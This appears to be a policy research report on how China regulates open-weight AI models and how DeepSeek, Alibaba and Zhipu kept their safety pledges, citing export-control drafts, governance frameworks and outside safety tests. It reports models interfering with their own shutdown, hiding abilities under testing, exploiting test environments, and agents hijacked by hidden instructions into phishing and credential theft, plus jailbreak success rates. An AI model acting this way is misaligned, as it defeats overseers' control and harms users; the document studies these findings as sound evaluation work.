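- For strategic and frontier technology, they would face export controls and have to pass a security assessment.
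- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or developers would open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would go further with a "negative list" of models that developers may not open-source. It would cover models whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The Chinese commitments lack a red line like this. The vulnerability criterion looks too broad as Cheung and Wang summarise it, since any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities. To be workable, it would need a threshold, such as whether the model can break into well-defended systems without expert help.

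Cheung and Wang think official interest is moving towards tiers, and note that Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to a general audience by late July. But in August they still described it as a discussion among legal scholars and party media. Neither Chen's nor Huang's scheme binds DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

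Official guidance addresses the dangers of open weights much more directly than the law does. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued in a new version each September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. Geopolitechs described the first version as a toolbox rather than a new hard law, and the CAC called the framework a TC260 technical document when it announced version 2.0. A company does not break the law by departing from the framework, although regulators may later turn parts of it into mandatory standards.

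Version 2.0 (September 2025) has more than 30 measures for the stages of a model's life, from development to everyday use, while the first version was largely a statement of principles. Carnegie Endowment (2025) read the new version partly as a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Carnegie also noted that the party was still focused on the risks of information content.

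Geopolitechs found that both versions cover knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons. Version 1.0 mentioned the danger that AI could help malicious actors obtain it, and version 2.0 lists its spread as a specific risk. Both versions also mention AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. The countermeasures in 2.0 include kill switches, open-source and supply chain security, and a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, though a rollback can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

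TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) compares open and closed models in a paragraph on unreliable safety mechanisms. According to the framework, one company alone designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users can't adjust them. In open-source models, the mechanisms "may be removed, weakened or bypassed" (可能被解除、削弱或绕过), and it is impossible to "achieve global updates and repairs" (实现全局更新修复).

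The passage shows a clear understanding of why open weights are different, but it only describes the risk and sets no test that a model must pass. A regulator could easily turn it into a rule by requiring developers to test a model with its refusals removed before they upload it.

TC260 covers cyberattacks in more detail. It warns that AI lets attackers carry out complex operations by giving instructions in everyday language, and that they might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It also describes agents that attack other systems while carrying out a legitimate task.

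One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The preface raises the possibility that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or manage. TC260 also collects reports of models that edited or disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. Concordia AI later tested a DeepSeek model for the first of these behaviours. TC260 calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

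Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026 that the CAC, China's AI regulator, had flagged the risks of loss of control and of combining AI with biology. This is a change of emphasis for the CAC, whose filing tests concentrate on illegal content. But the warning creates no duty for developers. The obvious next step would be to add tests for both risks to the filing process, though these would cover open weights only if the CAC also applied the process to uploads.

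### The export control draft of October 2026

The commerce ministry has come closer than the CAC to regulating the publication of weights. According to Cheung and Wang, the ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the talks, which Reuters reported in July, also covered overseas access to the companies' unreleased models.

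On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement lists 23 that concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The ministry took comments until 15 November. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology and may not export a prohibited one.

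The prohibited list includes technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, large models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category under Chinese data law), and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted list includes AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and models trained on "important data", one level below core data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentions certain chip designs and voice-recognition technologies.

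For the three developers, the most important entry restricts the core technology of large models. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that a model falls under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

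荣 applied these conditions to existing models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below the limit but would still qualify because 荣 places it in the global top ten. A small model like Qwen3.8-27B, with about 27 billion parameters, is far below the size limit and unlikely to meet the other two conditions.

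The draft's controls on large models have generous exceptions. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said they would not cover API access, apps, websites or lightweight models on users' own devices. They would cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, but licensing would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as a company's own overseas cloud. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. 荣 points out that this exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek has already published its full weights under the MIT licence. The exemption does not apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

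These conditions are better suited to protecting China's technological lead than to safety. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, and the top-ten condition works similarly. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after ten better models appear. Another motive is to stop Chinese AI companies from moving abroad with their technology. 荣 links the controls to Manus, an agent developed in China. Its company moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta, but Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026.

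Safety is part of the official case too. In answers reported by Xinhua, the ministry warned that attackers could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The draft's prohibition on that technology is the closest it comes to a red line. The prohibition appears to target technology for producing malware, but it is unclear whether a general coding model that could produce it after retraining would be covered.

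### Whether a first publication of weights is an export

Open-sourcing a model on the list probably requires an export licence. The strongest evidence is the ministry's own explanation, in which the spokesperson named open-sourcing AI technology among the kinds of technology export that would get automatic licensing. If open-sourcing were outside the controls, it would not need even an automatic licence.

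The exemption for public technology fits this reading, because it covers technology that has *already* (已) entered the public domain, and new weights are not public until the developer uploads them. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that companies have already open-sourced, which are outside the controls, from future open releases, which can get an automatic licence. The first upload would therefore be a controlled export, but it would also remove the weights from control, so anyone could then pass them on freely.

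The spokesperson's general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. An upload to Hugging Face clearly meets that test, and an upload to ModelScope probably does too if people abroad can download the files.

An interim rule applies while the draft is pending. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft, and they decide for themselves whether theirs falls within it. 商务部 names three kinds of export that require registration:

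- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the technology's owner or actual controller.

The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The announcement doesn't mention open-sourcing, but an open licence such as MIT permits people abroad to use the technology, so open-sourcing fits the second case.

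The form is poorly suited to open weights. Companies have to give details of the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. A developer that publishes weights has no single recipient or destination, doesn't know all the uses, and charges nothing for the download.

*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the CCTV account 玉渊谭天, reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. This is good evidence that at least some companies already treat publication as something they must register. It also indicates that the process is quick, since the rule was only a week old. The account had an obvious interest in showing that the policy was working smoothly, but inventing a registration by a company as closely watched as DeepSeek would have been risky.

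Putting these rules together, a developer that only wants to publish weights faces a short procedure:

1. If the research is ethically sensitive, take it through the company's ethics committee, with an outside review in the listed cases.
2. Check whether the model meets a condition in the export control draft. Most small models won't.
3. If it does, register it with the commerce ministry. Once the revised catalogue takes effect, a developer would apply for an automatic licence instead.
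4. Upload the weights. The 2023 Measures require no filing unless the company also offers a public service in mainland China.

None of these steps requires a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. The automatic licence is meant to let developers export more or less as soon as they report (即报即出), so the state would have little time to examine a model before its release. The licence would still be a significant change, because officials would know about the most powerful open releases in advance and could slow them down by making the licence less automatic. The state would prohibit the export of models trained on core data, so developers presumably could not publish those models' weights, however safe the models were.

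Alibaba, for example, must meet the CAC's rules to offer Qwen4-Max, whose weights are still closed, to the public in China. If it later decided to publish the weights, and the model met one of the three conditions, Alibaba would also have to register with the commerce ministry or get a licence. It would not have to show the ministry that the model would be safe if someone removed its refusals.

### The rules side by side

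| Rule | Binding? | Does it reach published weights? | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | No, unless someone uses the weights for a public service in mainland China | Illegal content, discrimination, misuse of personal data |
| TC260 security requirements (2024) and later national standard | Formally recommended, but important for filing | Only indirectly, through services built on the model | The same harms, plus unreliable answers |
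| Measures on humanlike AI services (2026) | Yes | No | Harm from sustained emotional interaction |
| Ethics review measures (2023) | Yes, for sensitive research | Indirectly, during development | Unethical or poorly controlled research |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, but its AI article adds no duties for developers | No | AI risk in general |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | No | Covers their risks without restricting release | A wide range, including cyberattacks and loss of control |
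| Scholars' draft AI laws and tier proposals | No | Some would restrict or ban publication | National security, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| Interim export registration (from 16 October 2026) | Yes | Probably, on first publication of a listed model | Uncontrolled transfer of technology abroad |
| Draft export catalogue (October 2026) | Not until the final version takes effect | Yes for listed models, with automatic licensing for most open releases | Loss of key technology, malicious code, exposure of sensitive data |

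## What the developers have disclosed about keeping the pledges

Zhipu did not keep the Seoul commitment that is easiest to check, the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By its own account in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it still had none in spring 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made that promise. All three companies promised in China to test models before release and to tell the public about safety measures and risks, but they publish so little that outsiders can rarely tell whether they have kept these promises.

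### Zhipu's missing framework

The simplest audit is a list. For METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the American non-profit, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, goes through the companies that signed in Seoul and links to any safety framework they have published. It does not endorse the contents, so a place on the list shows only that a document exists. In December 2025 the 20 signatories fell into three groups:

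- Twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Two had published something narrower. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.
- Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

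A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had recorded Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The entry closely matches the wording of a multiple-choice answer in the institute's company survey, so it probably came from Zhipu itself. In the next survey, sent out in April 2026, Zhipu instead chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Zhipu may have been counting an internal draft the first time. Either way, METR seems to have been right, and when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Zhipu was nearly 16 months late. DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, also had no public framework by then, and its policy on withholding weights came only in December 2026.

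Some of Zhipu's other survey answers suggest that it has written more than it has published. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, but had not published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. This is a weak reason not to publish, since companies can revise a framework as they learn more, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done.

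Zhipu also reported a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's unacceptable-risk threshold, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI said it had no written duty to notify anyone outside the company. Zhipu's stated policy is stricter, but it depends on a threshold that Zhipu has not published. If the threshold exists, the Chinese authorities might learn that a GLM model had crossed it without OpenAI or other developers finding out.

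Zhipu had examples to work from. METR has written sample frameworks, including one for developers not yet at the frontier. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing severe risks, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used the British AI safety institute's testing software. A Chinese developer could have adapted the Shanghai framework without appearing to copy an American rival.

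### How other Seoul signatories have done

Zhipu was not the only signatory without a published framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 17 signatories based outside China (about 71%) had published one, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. The other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined only three days before the deadline, but they had another ten months after it to publish. AI Frontiers also found in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

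Developers that release open weights did worse than the others. Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute have all published weights, and none had a framework. Meta published one after years of releasing open models, so it is possible to do both, though open weights may make a framework harder to write.

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies using the same questions. The table below combines its findings on frameworks with the companies' survey answers about whether independent organisations tested their flagship models for dangerous capabilities before release.

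| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Framework by June 2026 | Independent testing before release | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | No survey response | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No survey response | F |
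| DeepSeek | No | No | No survey response | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No survey response | F |

Zhipu's "no" on testing matters because Seoul signatories promised red-teaming by outsiders as well as by their own staff, but it doesn't quite prove a breach. The survey defined independent testers as organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, so Zhipu could have hired a contractor and still answered no. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered yes even though they compensate some of their testers, but they also named the organisations involved, so outsiders can ask those organisations what they did. OpenAI's list included the American and British governments' AI testing institutes.

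The leading companies have been better at publishing the frameworks they promised than at keeping their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. The experts who graded the companies complained that few thresholds contain numbers and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. They judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

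Zhipu clearly failed by not publishing a framework. Publishing one might not have made Zhipu stop, but it would at least have given other developers a standard to hold the company to.

Some of the American companies may also have published their frameworks more because of legislation than because of their promises in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now set out what a large developer's framework must contain, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds. China has no equivalent law, so Zhipu's main reason to publish a framework is its promise in Seoul. If companies keep such promises only when a law backs them, that is a reason not to rely on voluntary agreements in either country.

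### How the three developers earned their grades

The index's grades cover much more than compliance with either pledge. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

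The experts graded the domains they knew best against fixed standards, so one company's grade did not depend on another's. They chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

| Domain | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
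| Current harms | D- | C- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D |
| **Overall** | **F (0.47)** | **D- (0.87)** | **D- (0.88)** |
| Previous edition, winter 2025 | D | D- | D |

The failing grades for risk assessment matter most for open-weight models. The institute looked for evidence that each company had tested its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

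It found slightly more for Zhipu's GLM-5. Zhipu said that it had released the same version of the model that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but it gave no details of them. Its technical report gave a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Zhipu presented the score as a measure of ability, not risk, although attackers can use the same skill. Without a published threshold, nobody outside Zhipu can tell how close 43.2% is to a level at which it would withhold the weights.

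All three companies did best on current harms, where grades depend heavily on standard safety benchmarks. Alibaba did better there than the experts had expected. The experts also credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that developers and users did not want. This was one of the few areas in which Alibaba was more open than Zhipu.

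Alibaba and Zhipu earned a little credit on safety frameworks for having dedicated safety teams. The institute also raised scores slightly for signing safety commitments, though one expert dismissed the commitments as generic. Its evidence sheets list all three companies as signatories of the July 2025 version of the Chinese commitments, but their names appear only on the December 2024 version.

Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which works under the same regulators and did not sign. Mistral, another signatory, came last. This comparison shows no sign that signing made a company safer or more open overall, though it involves only a few companies, which differ in many other ways.

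Zhipu does cooperate more readily with outside reviewers. It answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in July 2025, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (*FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it. It is unclear whether this openness comes from the Seoul commitments or from the same attitude that led Zhipu to sign them.

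### How much weight the grades can bear

The grades are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safe they are. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it can't verify companies' claims and that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would get a poor grade. DeepSeek and Alibaba made this problem worse in their own cases by not answering the survey.

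DeepSeek's F should be read with particular caution. The institute selected companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it in the index for one more edition because of its continued research. DeepSeek then released V4, and some of the evidence sheets cover that model while others cover the older V3.2. DeepSeek's fall from D to F may also reflect changes to the index, which gained two indicators and one expert after the previous edition.

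Some indicators have little to do with either pledge, including military use, whistleblower protection, and whether a company answered the institute's own survey. For governance, the experts had so little information about DeepSeek and Zhipu that some found almost nothing to evaluate. Others noted that nobody had reported whistleblower retaliation at either company, but counted a documented case against Alibaba, which still got the higher grade.

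The institute tried to avoid penalising companies merely for being Chinese. It gave the experts a summary of Chinese law in each domain and suggested that Chinese companies might make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators in other ways. The experts did not think this was enough. They told all three companies to publish a framework and start more safety research of their own, calling total reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". The institute found no binding national rule in China requiring tests for severe risks, which would have made that criticism unfair.

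### What the companies reported under the Chinese commitments

In July 2025, seven months after signing the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek and other major companies described on a CAICT website how they had carried them out. The commitments set no deadline for disclosure, so the companies were reasonably prompt. DeepSeek's participation also makes it less likely that the company had quietly abandoned its commitments.

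These are the companies' own accounts of their work. In January 2026 CAICT still left checking them for the future, so outsiders could not rely on it to have confirmed what a company said it had done.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence relevant to several of the promises, although it did not set out to audit the Chinese pledge.

| Subject of the promise | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
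|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Received no credit for one | Qwen safety team, plus Alibaba's security team | "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff |
| Testing before release | No published dangerous-capability tests for V4 | None for Qwen 3.5 Max | Says it evaluated GLM-5, without giving details |
| Public account of how the model should behave | None | None | None |

Zhipu gave the fullest description of its team. The Safety Center works on immediate product safety, including classifiers that detect harmful content and ways to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Of this work, people who download the weights would get only the jailbreak resistance trained into the model. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term research, such as studying whether models deceive their developers.

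A safety team of about ten people is small for a company that competes with the world's best open models, though headcount is a crude measure. Outsiders also can't verify the number or tell whether the team has the authority to delay a release, and the same is true of Alibaba's two teams. The Chinese commitments call for a safety team under a named leader, so the companies could make this promise easier to check by disclosing who decides when a model is ready.

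Testing is even harder to check. The Chinese pledge requires red-teaming before each release or update but does not require companies to publish the results. A developer that tests a model carefully and keeps the results to itself would fully honour that promise, but the public could not distinguish it from one that skipped the tests.

The disclosure promise is easier for outsiders to check, because it requires companies to tell the public about their safety measures and their models' limits. None of the three companies publishes the standing instructions its chatbot receives before each conversation, or a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Google DeepMind and Mistral also publish neither, though Anthropic publishes both.

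The companies also pledged in the China AI Industry Alliance's text to "Share research findings with the public transparently". The Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with some safety research built into its products, but found little evidence that any of the three had engaged with the most extreme risks.

Information about incidents mostly goes to the state. Chinese rules require providers to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, and the Future of Life Institute cites only these legal duties in its entries on incident reporting for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but it lists nine public reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026 on how people had tried to misuse its models. Such reports help other developers recognise the same attacks. They would be especially useful from companies that publish weights, because those companies can't see most of the misuse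 and depend on others to notice it.

### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, searching for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, drawing on a Reuters report.

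| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

These totals combine DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu with ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, so they can't show which of the three discloses most. Even if all nine results available by launch came from these three, they would have averaged three each in more than five years.

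The timing of the results is as worrying as the total, because 22 of the 31 appeared only after launch. If a model's weights are open, many people may already have downloaded them by then, so a late result can only serve as a warning.

The 3.6% figure may still understate how well the companies have kept their pledges. The count begins in 2021, well before either pledge existed, so the earlier releases broke neither. The average of 95 releases per company also suggests that SemiAnalysis counted many smaller versions and variants. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in several sizes, and closely related ones could reasonably share a safety report.

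Suppose that only a quarter of the 857 releases came after the Chinese companies signed their pledge, and that all 31 results belonged to those releases. Even under this generous assumption, the share with a published result would be low, at about 14%.

More importantly, neither pledge requires a company to publish a test result for every model. The count of 813 releases with no safety disclosure is more relevant to the Chinese commitments, in which companies promised to inform the public about risks and safety measures. Releases since December 2024 that came with no safety information are hard to reconcile with that promise, unless the company provided the information elsewhere, such as in a service agreement.

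China Economic Review notes that companies could have run tests privately. They almost certainly ran some for the filings that the CAC requires of public chatbots. Those filings aren't public, so SemiAnalysis could not count them, and they can't reassure a rival developer that is deciding whether to delay its own model. Given what the CAC asks for, the filings might reveal little about severe risks even if they were published.

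The figures also lack a matching count for American or European companies, which release many small models too. A fairer study would include only the main models released since January 2025 and apply the same test to developers in every country. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on flagship models comes closest to this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published results on biological or cyber risks for their flagship models, though xAI's were limited. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral had published no such risk assessment by June 2026.

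## What tests of the published models show

DeepSeek's newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably than its older ones. In July 2026, US government testers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted misuse better than other Chinese open models. But people could still often get harmful help from both companies' models, especially without guardrails. Most of these tests took place after the weights were public, so they are better evidence of how safe a model is than of whether its developer kept its promise to test it before release.

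### CAICT's grades for 15 models

CAICT, the state institute that drafted the Chinese commitments, launched its own AI safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025, seven months after the signing, it released results for 15 models, all made by the three developers. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, gives the grades:

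| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The grades are in ascending order of risk, but ChinAI doesn't give the cut-offs between them, so it is hard to tell how badly a model has to do to count as high risk. CAICT assessed the models on writing computer code, so a "high" grade is no evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen. The totals also don't show which developer did worst, because the two high-risk models could be the only two DeepSeek models in the test or two of Alibaba's nine.

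Still, CAICT put 11 of the 15 models in the two riskiest grades, which suggests it did not cover up problems for companies that had signed its own pledge.

CAICT didn't name the models in most of its other results. For example, it reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. That means the rate tripled, but it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. One exception is DeepSeek's R1. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested it together and found that 6% of its reasoning involved sensitive categories of content.

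CAICT has a reason to protect companies' names, because it relies on them to take part. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. A company that expects a bad grade can presumably stay away. This arrangement may encourage developers to fix problems quietly, but it does little to help a business deciding whether to download Qwen, or a rival that wants to know whether Alibaba has kept its commitments.

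### DeepSeek's own tests and the one it paid for

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in a Nature paper. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate without external guardrails and much better with them. This is the right comparison for an open model, but the paper appeared eight months after DeepSeek published the weights, and the company has since moved on to its V4 models.

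The fullest results for a newer model come from a test that DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the August version of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship. Concordia tested the model with and without guardrails for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also compared the model with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

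DeepSeek paid for the work, and Concordia sells consulting to AI companies, so it has a reason to keep clients happy. To limit this problem, the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek gave up any right to review, change or block the findings. The results aren't especially flattering:

- **Dangerous abilities.** V4 Pro was behind the best closed and the best open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks.
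- **Change since April.** The August version was substantially safer overall. It was more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly worse at this than the other models.
- **Resistance to attack.** When testers adapted their attempts to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area.
- **Guardrails.** Adding them improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

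V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open models when it had guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. So DeepSeek can keep its hosted service fairly safe while publishing weights that are considerably less safe. Concordia similarly warns that a less capable model isn't necessarily less risky to release.

Concordia found that V4 Pro sometimes interfered with its own shutdown, but the model also frequently showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, including on a shutdown benchmark. This makes the finding harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or might treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. Concordia also saw some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, although few of these attempts amounted to an actual shortcut.

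In an earlier, separate test, the American research group FAR.AI also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

Concordia published its report in late November, about three months after the version it tested came out. DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying for a test it couldn't control, but a test before release would have been more useful. Stan reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI examine its Hy4 model that same month, before releasing it.

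### American and British government tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

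CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to divert the agent from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

CAISI is not a neutral tester. It was directed to evaluate Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said when announcing the results "that American AI dominates". CAISI also counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable to measure but unrelated to either pledge. Still, a political motive can't easily explain a difference as large as 94% to 8%, and CAISI has since published results that favour a Chinese developer.

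**DeepSeek V4 Pro.** In its next report on DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which DeepSeek could not have trained on. The report covered ability and cost but not safeguards. Still, it shows how much a developer's choice of tests can change the results, and developers also choose the tests when they check their own models for danger.

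**GLM-5.2.** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at its release, and its results on safeguards were mixed:

- CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.
- On ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, it never refused. Nothing in those tasks was openly malicious, which is presumably why the model's training did not stop it.
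- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.
- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. Attacks that CAISI developed for each model had more success, though GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added guardrails, while the American models had theirs switched on. The comparison is unfair to Zhipu as a measure of how well each company trains its models to refuse, but it is the right one for judging the risk of misuse, because people can get the models in these forms. Zhipu had published no results of its own on safeguards, agent security or cyber ability for GLM-5.2.

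These results are some of the best evidence that Zhipu, the only one of the three to sign the commitments in Seoul, might train its models more carefully than its Chinese rivals. But the evidence is thin, because GLM-5.2 was newer than the models it beat and its successor, GLM-5.3, did poorly in other tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks set by the security firm Irregular.

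The table shows CAISI's cyber scores from the GLM-5.2 report. For these tests, CAISI switched off the American models' external guardrails so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known flaws in a browser engine | 21% | No score | 38% | 41% | 57% |
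| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 32% (estimated) | 48% | 71% | 66% |

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models take four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test.

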